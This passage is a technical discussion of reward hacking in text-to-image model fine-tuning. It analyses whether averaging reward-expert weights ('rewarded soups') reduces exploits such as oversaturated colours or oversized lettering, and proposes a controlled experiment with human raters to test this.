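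When rewards share a blind spot, one remedy is to add a reward that lacks it. Hong and colleagues built such a reward by asking a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and used about 200 example images to improve the question's wording. The reward picked the image without artifacts in 80% of the pairs. Adding it to the joint training on HPS and the detector raised the larger model's realism score from 0.570 to 0.647.

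A developer could train a separate expert on this reward and add it to a soup. If two experts show a defect in 90% of their images and the new expert shows it in 0.1%, the geometric mean predicts that a soup with equal shares of all three would show it in 30%. No one appears to have tried this.

### Reduced reward misspecification

Rame and colleagues argue that rewarded soups reduce reward misspecification, by which they mean the gap between the training reward and what the user actually wants. Their lemma makes two assumptions. The first is that the soups include a best available model for every trade-off between the rewards R₁, …, Rₙ. The second is that the user's true reward is a weighted average of the training rewards:

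R̂ = μ₁R₁ + … + μₙRₙ, with every μᵢ ≥ 0 and μ₁ + … + μₙ = 1

Under these assumptions, some λ gives a soup that is optimal for R̂. This follows almost directly from the definition of Pareto optimality.

The lemma doesn't cover exploits, which raise the rewards without raising the true value. Suppose a clean image scores 0.6 on both rewards, while an exploit image scores 0.9 on both but looks worse to people. Every weighted average of the rewards is 0.9 for the exploit image and 0.6 for the clean one, so no choice of μ ranks the images as people would. A soup that is optimal for any of these averages will favour the exploit.

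The situation is better when the rewards disagree. If the exploit image scores 0.9 on the first reward and 0.2 on the second, its weighted average is below 0.6 whenever the first reward's weight is less than 4/7. A user can then avoid the exploit by choosing λ well. Soups can correct this kind of misspecification, provided that at least one reward gives the exploit a low score.

It is also doubtful that one-shot soups are Pareto-optimal. After four merges, Chen and colleagues' model scores higher than their one-shot equal soup on all three training rewards, on both generators. Rame and colleagues define optimality relative to a fixed training procedure, which excludes such comparisons, but a user who can choose the procedure has no reason to exclude them.

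Unlike in the lemma, a developer can choose λ using human ratings instead of a weighted average of the rewards. This would help the developer find the λ at which an exploit becomes too common, but it wouldn't remove an exploit that is equally frequent at every λ.

### An experiment that would decide the question

The most informative experiment would measure how often an exploit appears as the interpolation weight λ changes. It would need three pairs of fine-tuned models, because each possible outcome requires a different relationship between the rewards.

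| Experts | Exploit to count | Prediction for the soup |
|---|---|---|
| OCR and GenEval | Oversized lettering | As frequent as in the shrunken OCR expert |
| HPS and object detector | Busy, oversaturated scenes | Less frequent than in the shrunken HPS expert |
| PickScore and HPSv2 | Oversaturated colours | More frequent than in the shrunken PickScore expert |

The researchers should define each exploit before they average any models. For lettering, a text detector can measure what fraction of the picture the letters cover. For colour, they can set a saturation threshold that the base model rarely exceeds. They would then generate images at eleven values of λ, using the same prompts and starting noise throughout.

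The first control is the shrunken expert, θ₀ + λΔ₁. It differs from the soup θ₀ + λΔ₁ + (1 − λ)Δ₂ only by the second expert's contribution. If p₀ and p₂ are the exploit's frequencies in the base model and the second expert, the geometric mean predicts a specific gap between the soup and the control:

log odds(soup) − log odds(shrunken expert) = (1 − λ) · [log odds(p₂) − log odds(p₀)]

A gap of zero means the exploit only fades, a negative gap means the second expert suppresses it, and a positive gap means the second expert contributes to it. With LoRA experts, researchers must average and scale the products BA, not the factors B and A separately.

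A thousand images per model would be enough for most values of λ. At a frequency of 23%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, small enough to easily distinguish 23% from the 9% expected under suppression in the earlier example. Eleven soups and eleven shrunken experts would require 22,000 images per pair, less than half of what Chen and colleagues generated for a single three-reward grid.

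The soup and the shrunken expert can have different first rewards at the same λ, because the second expert may also raise the first expert's reward. The researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with the shrunken expert's coefficient chosen to match the soup's first reward. They also need a jointly trained model that matches the soup on both rewards, which they could find by training with several reward weights, saving checkpoints often, and picking the closest match. The joint runs should use the same prompts, adapter rank and KL penalties as the experts.

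Human raters have to judge whether the difference matters. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in reward scores while people judge the images to be worse or to contain undesirable patterns, and no automatic score can establish that human judgment. Raters who don't know which model made an image should say whether they see the exploit, and then choose between images from the averaged model and images from each matched control.

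Prabhudesai and colleagues collected 500 responses per question to compare their training method with others, but they didn't ask people about their mixture. With 500 independent responses, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, so a true preference of 55% would be barely detectable. A thousand responses would reduce the margin to 3.1 points. Raters should also see several images for the same prompt side by side, because they can't recognize a narrow style from a single image.

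The researchers should train each expert with at least three random seeds, because two runs on the same reward may find different exploits. If they test only one pair, and its average happens to show few exploits, averaging could look safer than it is.
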